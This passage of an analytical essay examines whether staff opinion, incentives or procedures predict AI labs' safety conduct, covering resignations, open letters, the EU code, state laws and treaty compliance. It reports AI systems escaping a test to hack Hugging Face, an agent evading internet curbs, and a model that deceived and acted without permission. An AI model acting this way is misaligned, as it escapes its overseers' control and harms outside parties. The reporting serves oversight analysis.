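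In the months that followed, these people had much less success getting the company to change course on safety. Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of the company's total. He resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI shut the team down and spread its work across other groups. Kokotajlo estimated that only 16 or so of about 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained by late summer, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He said those who left had not coordinated their departures and were "individually giving up".

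By Kokotajlo's count, about 14 specialists left OpenAI one at a time, which was far easier for the company to absorb than losing almost all its staff in a single week would have been. This fits the scarce-talent argument if that argument is limited to people who leave together. But the demands also differed. The board could reinstate Altman with one decision, while giving a fifth of the computing power to safety research would have taken resources from products every month.

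### A bill and a military contract

The statement on SB 1047 came from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They argued that the companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models might cause severe harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying it would slow innovation, and did not change its position. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

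This is less damaging to forecasts based on staff opinion than it looks. The statement came from about 120 current and former employees of four companies, whose views can't show what most OpenAI employees thought. OpenAI had also announced its opposition before the statement came out, and reversing a public position is more awkward than choosing one. Kokotajlo and others who had resigned from OpenAI wrote to Newsom to criticise the company's stance, but they could no longer threaten to quit.

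Anthropic supported the same bill, with some reservations. The two labs were competing for the same customers and staff, so competition alone does not explain why they took different sides. Their leaders had different views, and Anthropic had recruited safety researchers who had quit OpenAI, including Leike. We can't tell from this case which of these mattered more.

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was asking Google and OpenAI for the same permission. Employees of both companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to stand together and refuse. They wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

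They were trying to solve between companies the coordination problem that Kovařík describes among employees. The organisers verified signatures and let people stay anonymous, which should have reduced the fear of signing. On the first day, more than 160 people at Google and 40 at OpenAI signed, less than 0.1 per cent of the staff of Google's parent company and around 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's. The total eventually reached almost 900.

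Altman told his staff that he shared Anthropic's limits but still wanted a contract, in a memo described in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, and Nolan reports that it seemed to accept terms Anthropic had rejected. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Altman had hoped to protect his limits partly by technical means, such as keeping the models in the cloud and having cleared researchers track their use. He could therefore have believed he was keeping his word.

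A forecaster who knew that Altman and hundreds of employees opposed these uses might have wrongly predicted that OpenAI would refuse. Anthropic's refusal had created an opening for a competitor, and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. If OpenAI had refused, it would have lost the contract, and the military would still have had a supplier. At least one senior employee, head of robotics Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal, but one resignation could not put the company at risk as the 2023 revolt had.

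Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain on the strict incentives view. The government cancelled its contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign companies. Anthropic therefore accepted a serious disadvantage that its rivals had not agreed to share. It may have gained some goodwill, since more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a legal brief supporting it. Still, a company concerned only with revenue would probably have found a less damaging way to impress recruits.

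### Did one resignation slow the industry?

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, and staff at several labs then urged their executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards. Four days later Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and by the end of the month OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models. Much of this had begun before Coxon left, so his resignation can't account for all of it.

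Anthropic had called for a global pause in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and Altman had suggested in July that it might be time to slow down. On 18 August, three weeks before the resignation, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had already stopped part of its training for two weeks. It said it did this because some of its models had escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and because a new model, Astra, seemed likely to be dangerously good at hacking.

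In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Meanwhile, it carried on with other research and with its products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That was a small sum for a company considering a trillion-dollar share offering, but it excludes the cost of the delay.

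A separate incident triggered the September pause. On 20 September an agent in training got round OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. OpenAI's safety case, the written argument for why the training was safe, had assumed that this couldn't happen. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the fix and tested its systems further. Supporters of the procedures view can reasonably cite this case as evidence, since the incident disproved an assumption on which OpenAI's permission to continue depended. Public attention after Coxon's resignation may have made the response stricter, but OpenAI had paused in August without that attention.

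Coxon probably had more influence on what the executives said. In the week Coxon resigned, Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. But Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and Amodei cited the Hugging Face hack and AI's growing ability to improve itself as his reasons for urging slower development. Amodei also offered less than the pause some staff had asked for, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details needed work.

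More broadly, staff opinion may not have caused the slowdown, because the same events can change both staff opinion and company conduct even if neither affects the other. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts. Such incidents alarm researchers and also give executives their own reasons to be careful, including lawsuits, angry customers and hostile legislators.

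Competition law is a weaker explanation for how little the labs did. Two people told The New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause together. That might explain why there was no joint pause, but any lab could have paused alone without such an agreement. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

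He also ruled out a share offering in 2026, saying that OpenAI had work to do on safety. Business Today's *2026 public debut* reports that the company had been considering a delay until 2027 since June, when the market was volatile and shares in Musk's SpaceX had dropped sharply. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering. A forecaster can't learn much about either company's caution from the timing of a share sale, because companies have too many other reasons to choose a date.

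### When objecting is part of the job

On 28 September OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The training pause was a separate decision involving a different model, which had got round the internet restrictions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

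The staff did not need to write a letter in this case, because their job was to test the model against a standard. The head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said publicly that the model had fallen short. OpenAI gave up the release just before its annual conference for software developers, where it has often shown new products. Customers dislike a model that misreports what it has done, so commercial caution might have led to the same decision. But the testers found the problem, and executives would have had to overrule them openly to release the model.

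### Three dismissals and two accounts

About the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI and investigated the Hugging Face hack. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and says she coined the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular.

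In an open letter, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the rules in place at the time. Wang said that she had accidentally opened a sensitive email because the company had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she had reported it within minutes.

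Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had warned about the loss of monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints the full statement. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* notes that the company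 did not say what the three researchers had done.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what either side has published. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have been troublesome. It would help to know how OpenAI treats employees who share similar information with a supplier or customer. It would also help to see how much access the outside assessors eventually get, because the researchers feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to limit it.

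Whoever is right, the dismissals make staff opinion harder to measure. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former co-workers had become afraid to speak. If OpenAI staff who agreed with the next open letter were only half as likely to sign as they had been in July, signatures would fall from 394 to 197 even though nobody had changed their mind. An executive might then conclude that staff were no longer worried.

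### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continued. He said no particular incident had led to the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to safety, security and related work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

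Losing six weeks would matter if Amodei's description of the race is accurate. He said that only a few months usually separate the American labs from each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year. If Anthropic led its American rivals by three months, it would lose about half of that lead. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of lost work in late 2026 might equal about 12 weeks at the earlier pace.

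OpenAI published proposals the same day calling for limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities, but UA.News does not mention any matching delay. Anthropic therefore seems to have slowed down without waiting for its main rival. That counts against the strict incentives view and against forecasts that relied on Anthropic's promise to adopt most of its pacing measures only if the whole industry did.

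There are less flattering explanations. Anthropic had completed its share offering on 19 November, raising about $81 billion, so the announcement could no longer lower the price at which it sold those shares. Its stock rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though investors may have been reacting to something else. Amodei made the announcement in an essay that also proposed new federal laws, and a company is more persuasive in asking Congress to slow everyone down if it has already slowed down itself. Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hold back its competitors.

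Outsiders also can't check whether the model would have been ready to train in November. If not, the delay was a smaller sacrifice than it seems. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit could eventually find out.

The delay gave employees who had wanted a slowdown some of what they had asked for. But Amodei had signed the July statement himself and spent months arguing for slower development, so a forecaster who had read only his essays would have predicted the delay about as well as one who had also surveyed his staff.

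### When staff get what they want

Comparing the demands shows when staff opinion might have added something to a forecast.

| What staff wanted | Had top executives backed it? | Was a mass departure likely? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google to leave Project Maven (2018) | No | No | Left, but lifted its weapons ban in 2025 |
| OpenAI to bring back Altman (2023) | Yes, against the board | Yes | Brought him back |
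| OpenAI to give its safety team the promised computing power (2024) | They had promised it | No | Closed the team |
| OpenAI to support SB 1047 (2024) | No | No | Opposed it |
| OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's terms (2026) | In part | No | Made a deal |
| Anthropic to slow down (2026) | Yes | No | Delayed one model |

Staff were most successful when executives wanted the same thing, but that wasn't always enough. OpenAI's leaders had promised computing power for safety and said they shared Anthropic's limits on military use, yet the safety team struggled to get the computing power and OpenAI still made its deal with the Pentagon. Executives' agreement is therefore better evidence when they have already given something up for it, and in those cases staff opinion adds little to the forecast.

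The threat of mass departure worked in 2023, but that is one case, and the staff were supporting their chief executive. Nobody knows what would happen if 95 per cent of a lab's employees threatened to leave because its chief executive wouldn't slow down. They would have more trouble finding somewhere to go, because the rival labs would be racing too. Google's staff won in 2018 without their chief executive's support or another employer lined up, probably because the contract was small and the publicity was bad.

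Six disputes are too few to establish a rule, and they are also the ones that became public. If an executive drops a project after two researchers complain in private, there is no open letter to count. Staff may therefore have more influence than the table suggests, or they may have less, because employees who expect to lose often don't organise.

Some employees are now trying to make collective action easier. In September 2026, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. The coalition could matter a good deal if it collects conditional pledges, such as a promise to stop work that takes effect only once 1,000 colleagues have made it. Nobody would have to go first, and a lab that had seen only occasional resignations could suddenly face a strike.

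## How AI companies respond once a safety rule exists

Employees who want to hold a lab to its safety commitments need to know what it promised and whether the promise changed its behavior. Rules that several labs faced at once are the most useful for finding this out, because they let us compare how different labs responded to the same text.

### One code, three answers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The duties began on 2 August 2025, whether or not a company had signed the code. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies.

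OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral are on the European Commission's list of signatories to the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright provisions as an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews (2025).

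Google signed despite having similar complaints. It worried about copyright law, slow approvals and having to reveal trade secrets, according to The AI Track's *26 Tech Firms Back EU AI Code as Enforcement Begins*. A forecaster who had read only the two companies' objections would have struggled to predict which one would refuse to sign.

Companies had a financial reason to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta could have signed just one chapter, as xAI did, because the Commission had said that companies could opt out of the others, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Meta refused, perhaps because it had been letting anyone download its models, which makes their later use hard to control.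 It had also fought the Commission for years over other laws, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its shareholder votes. Any of these would explain the refusal, but we can't tell which did from a single case.

### Two state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is milder than SB 1047, which he had vetoed a year earlier. It requires large frontier labs to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Amodei has since said that the company argued for a stronger version. OpenAI had openly opposed SB 1047 but did not openly oppose SB 53. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it asked California to treat labs as compliant if they had signed the EU code or agreed to testing by the federal government. OpenAI had much the same leaders in both years, so the differences between the bills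 probably explain more of this change than anyone's disposition does.

New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, after Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and asked for a single national law. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to a political fund that had promised to spend heavily against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor. A forecast of OpenAI's official position based on Brockman's donations would have been wrong, though the donations may show what he hoped would happen to the next such bill.

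SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a lab violates its own framework, which gives labs a reason to promise less. A lab can be fined for skipping a named test it promised to run before every release, but a promise to test "as appropriate" gives a court almost nothing to enforce. The fines are also small. The computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face hack probably cost at least four times the maximum fine for one violation.

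Anthropic worked harder than any other lab for SB 53, but it was also careful about how much the law could hold it to. It already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, its own statement of how it would handle dangerous models. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the new document was weaker and placed no binding limits on models used only inside the company. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

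The first public dispute over SB 53 also depended on wording. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the relevant passage was ambiguous.

### Scoring companies against their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently looked for evidence that each company had met each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the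 whole team settled the rest.

Scores averaged 53 per cent and ranged from 83 per cent for OpenAI to 13 per cent for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and 11 companies scored zero. They did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models of that kind and so passed automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps promote the models.

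At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 that had been published by then. Six other companies that had made the promise, including Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, had not published one. The paper rated each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of what the typical framework lacked was already in another company's framework.

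The table combines these scores with the companies' responses to the EU code.

| Company | White House commitments | Seoul framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | Signed |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | Signed |
| Google | 77% | 20% | Signed |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Signed |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Signed |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Refused |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not on the list |
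| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Signed |
| xAI | Made none | 16% | Safety chapter only |

The eight companies with scores in both columns rank in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. A forecaster who knew how a company had handled the White House commitments could therefore have made a good guess at the quality of its Seoul framework. The percentages themselves aren't comparable, because one study measured whether companies had met fairly loose promises and the other measured documents against a demanding ideal.

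A company's response to the EU code would have been less useful for predicting the quality of its safety framework. Meta refused to sign the code, but its framework was slightly better than that of Google, which signed. xAI accepted the code's safety chapter, but its framework scored 5 per cent on risk treatment, the part that covers safeguards.

The close match between the two rankings could mean that some companies are consistently more careful. It could also mean that some are better at producing documents, since both studies relied on published material. Wang and colleagues found that the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on how to meet such commitments. Members averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41 per cent. Large policy teams probably helped, but money alone can't explain the gap, because Apple is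 richer than most of the companies that outscored it.

SaferAI, which employs Stelling and colleagues, had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. This could have biased the scores, though the researchers disclosed it and published their reasons for each one.

### From a document to a decision

Stelling and colleagues warn that a company with a low score may have good practices it hasn't published, and that a high-scoring company may have broken its promises. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report on them. A draft of its safety framework had set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Nobody outside xAI can say whether it removed them because of Grok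 4. But a company can avoid breaking a voluntary rule by rewriting it, and outsiders would have missed this change if xAI had never published the draft.

Most frameworks also leave the important decisions to the company's discretion. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least half marks for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but most used phrases such as "may consider" about drastic steps like pausing development. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies gave their trust and safety teams adequate resources or real authority. They found it only at Google and Inflection, and not at OpenAI, which had the highest overall score.

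Showing that a framework changed a decision requires knowing what the company would have done without it. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra comes close, because OpenAI had planned a launch and dropped it after testing. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is harder to interpret. OpenAI judged that it met the "Critical" threshold for hacking, the highest level in its framework, and released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recounts that testers also found the model easier to trick into ignoring its restrictions, and that OpenAI adjusted which requests it refuses. The tests evidently changed the product but didn't stop the launch, so a forecaster who assumed OpenAI wouldn't release a "Critical" model would have been wrong.

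Amodei gives an example of a larger sacrifice. Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. He says the company probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting. No law required the delay, so it is some of the best evidence that a lab will accept a disadvantage its rivals haven't agreed to share. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic has made real sacrifices for safety, but thinks other considerations forced the decision in several of the cases Amodei lists.

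According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued that new rules and laws would not be enough because the labs' culture also had to change. His job put him in a good position to compare the reports with the company's decisions, and he thought the company careless. This is one former employee's judgement, but it suggests that a thorough safety report does not prove that a lab is careful.

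### Rewriting the promises

A forecast based on a lab's safety framework is less reliable if the lab is willing to change the framework. Since 2025 the large labs have changed theirs, sometimes making them stricter and sometimes looser.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies now measure risk relative to their competitors in some way, which could let standards fall across the whole industry without any single company seeming to lower its own. Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework. In September 2025 it added the danger that a model could manipulate large numbers of people, and extended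 some of its safety reviews to models used only inside the company.

Anthropic made the most disputed change. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to slow down or stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough, whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in version 3, from February 2026, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes the new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

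Some parts of Anthropic's safety rules became stricter. The company must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and keep a public roadmap of its safety plans. Its chief executive, chief science officer, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust all get a chance to block major advances in capability. Its security measures must also protect against its own staff.

The incentives view explains the dropped promise very well, since slowing down alone is the worst outcome for a lab in the two-lab game. It explains Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 much less well, because the revised policy did not require the delay.

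Some revisions change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be justified, since early thresholds were guesses about models that didn't exist yet. But Stelling and colleagues point out that unless a company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or relaxed its standards.

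### What an outside check adds

In its August report on its own models, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from their misbehaving was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

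The reason the risk is low matters for forecasting. Good safeguards may keep it low as the models improve, but if it is low because the models are weak, it will probably rise with the next ones. A one-line summary of the report would look the same in both cases.

The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Studies of published frameworks cannot find this kind of gap between what a company publishes and what it does. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

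METR got much more access for its next review, including internal data and interviews with researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Without METR's access, outsiders would have had little basis for either judgement.

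Outsiders still can't check METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted a lot of the evidence. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a lab with something to hide could also give them.

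Reviewers can get a lab to correct its documents. METR (2026) found in May that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it. It is harder to show that a review has changed what a lab trains or releases. Anthropic announced its training delay less than four weeks after METR's November findings, but Amodei had been calling for slower development since September.

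### Pulp mills and corporate crime

Older industries have been regulated long enough for researchers to measure how companies responded. In *Shades of Green* (2003), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton compared 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the US states of Washington and Georgia. They collected pollution data, interviewed managers and sorted the managers by style. The styles ranged from reluctant compliers, who did only what the law required, to true believers, who thought cleaner production was both right and good business.

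Over about three decades, stricter regulation greatly reduced pollution and made the mills more alike. Most went beyond what the law required in some ways. Managers' styles and pressure from neighbours and environmental activists explained the remaining differences better than which government regulated a mill, which mattered little.

If AI labs are like the mills, the rule and its enforcement will mostly determine how careful labs are in general, and their managers will help determine which labs are more careful than others. The people view and the incentives view would then be answers to different questions. But the evidence for the effect of managers is weaker than it sounds, because Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton judged each mill's management style partly by what its managers had done about pollution, which almost guaranteed some link between style and pollution. Labs may also find it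 easier than mills to comply only on paper, because a regulator can measure the chemicals in a river below a mill, but nobody has an equally good way to measure how dangerous an AI model is.

*What Works?* (2016), a systematic review by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, combined the results of quantitative studies of efforts to deter corporate crime, grouped by type of intervention. Laws and punishments, taken separately, had small or inconsistent effects. Regular inspections looked more promising where regulators also educated companies or cooperated with them. The most reliable results came from studies of several methods used together.

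This fits Kagan and Scholz's argument that companies break rules out of calculation, principle or disorganisation, since a mixture of methods is more likely to reach all three kinds of company. The studies covered very different offences, and many did not use random assignment, so regulators may have inspected the worst companies most. Even so, the review gives little reason to expect much from a law that relies on modest fines without inspectors.

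### Too few labs to settle it

The best test of the people view would compare staff attitudes with compliance across many labs. The closest available substitute for attitudes is the share of staff who signed the July 2026 pacing statement, which was highest at Anthropic, then OpenAI, then Google. The scores for their Seoul frameworks followed the same order. But three companies can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. OpenAI also scored higher than Anthropic on the White House commitments, so the rankings don't match there. The signatures are a poor measure of attitudes, and they came later than both sets of scores.

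The incentives view best explains what labs have in common. Nearly all of them signed the EU code, asked for uniform national rules and kept their promises vague, despite having very different founders and staff. The view is less good at explaining why labs under similar pressure act differently, such as why Meta refused to sign the code or Anthropic held back Mythos. Supporters can always point to some difference in business model, but this only helps forecast a lab's response if they identify the difference beforehand.

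The procedures view explains why a lab can sincerely support a rule and still do little about it, and it gives forecasters useful details to check, such as whether leaders can overrule a safety committee. Organisational capacity also helps explain which companies publish on time. The procedures view doesn't explain well why labs rewrite their procedures when they do, as when Anthropic changed a policy that had been shaping its decisions.

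The main duties of the RAISE Act are due to begin in January 2027, so forecasters can record their predictions before then. Judging by the labs' past behavior, every large American lab will publish the required documents, and many of the commitments in them will be hard to enforce. Anthropic and OpenAI will probably publish more detail than xAI. It is much less certain whether any lab will delay a model because of the law, and outsiders may not be able to tell unless a group like METR has seen the original release plan.

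## Officials' views and the conduct of governments

No one can fine the United States or China the way California can fine a lab that breaks its own safety framework. If controlling AI requires an agreement between countries, someone has to forecast what their governments will sign and whether they will comply. The diplomats, scientists and elected leaders whom outsiders can observe most easily are often poor guides to either question.

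### More vetoes, elections and orders

A lab's position on a bill may come from four people in an office, but a government's position usually needs approval from many more. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how the State Department drafted the American position for negotiating the 1985 Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer, then cleared it with nine other bodies, including the Commerce and Energy Departments, NASA and the White House budget office. Each had its own aims, and a forecaster who knew the diplomats well might not have known anyone in the other nine.

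Elections can also replace a country's leaders during a negotiation. The United States had sponsored the Convention on the Law of the Sea, but after more than ten years of negotiations, a new American administration found the result unacceptable. Someone who had interviewed the original American negotiators could have understood their views perfectly and still predicted the wrong outcome.

Officials also have to carry out policies they dislike. A researcher who objects to a lab's plans can often join a rival, but a diplomat has only one foreign ministry to work for and has to present its position whatever they think of it. A diplomat's public statements are therefore better evidence of their instructions than of their opinions, which may have no effect on policy.

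Governments are easier to predict when it comes to following treaties. Chayes and Chayes point out that once a treaty is in force, civil servants normally presume they should follow it, so anyone who wants to break it has to persuade the others. This resembles Allison's picture of organisations that keep doing what they did before. The presumption helps forecast whether governments will meet routine obligations, but it is less useful for forecasting a secret programme that most civil servants have never heard of.

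### Failures nobody intended

Lawyers and political scientists disagree about why states keep agreements. Chayes and Chayes defend the managerial account, in which governments generally try to comply and most failures have causes other than a decision to cheat. The wording may be ambiguous, the government may be unable to do what it promised, or the changes may take time. On this account, the remedies are clearer rules, technical help and ways of settling disputes.

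Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove that states generally comply. They ask how a statistician should weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its consistent respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. But they do give examples of states that failed to comply because they lacked the capacity. By 1991, only about half the members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals had fully reported their consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to report it.

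An ambiguous treaty can cause trouble even when officials are conscientious. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, while Congress insisted on a reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that banned testing their components. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against detailed internal rules, and usually concluded that the device was too weak to count as a component. The rules were secret, so no Soviet lawyer could check them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests justified in the same way.

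Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop AI from "substantially automating" AI research. The managerial forecast is that both would try to comply but disagree about what "substantially" means, and that neither would know everything its private labs were doing. The most useful people to ask would be the lawyers who interpret the phrase and the technical staff who inspect the data centres.

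This account doesn't fit every treaty. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution in Europe, was clearly worded and gave its members enough time. Members with more political capacity did not comply better.

### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that governments usually comply with treaties but doubt that this is good news. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district make few mistakes despite losing 75 per cent of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may comply because they mostly sign treaties that are easy to keep.

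Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to depart a long way from what they would have done without it. On their enforcement account, deeper treaties need stronger punishments. Suppose a government gains g by cheating for one period, and the others then withdraw the treaty's benefits, worth b per period, for n periods. If each period counts for δ times as much as the one before, the punishment deters cheating when

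g ≤ b(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

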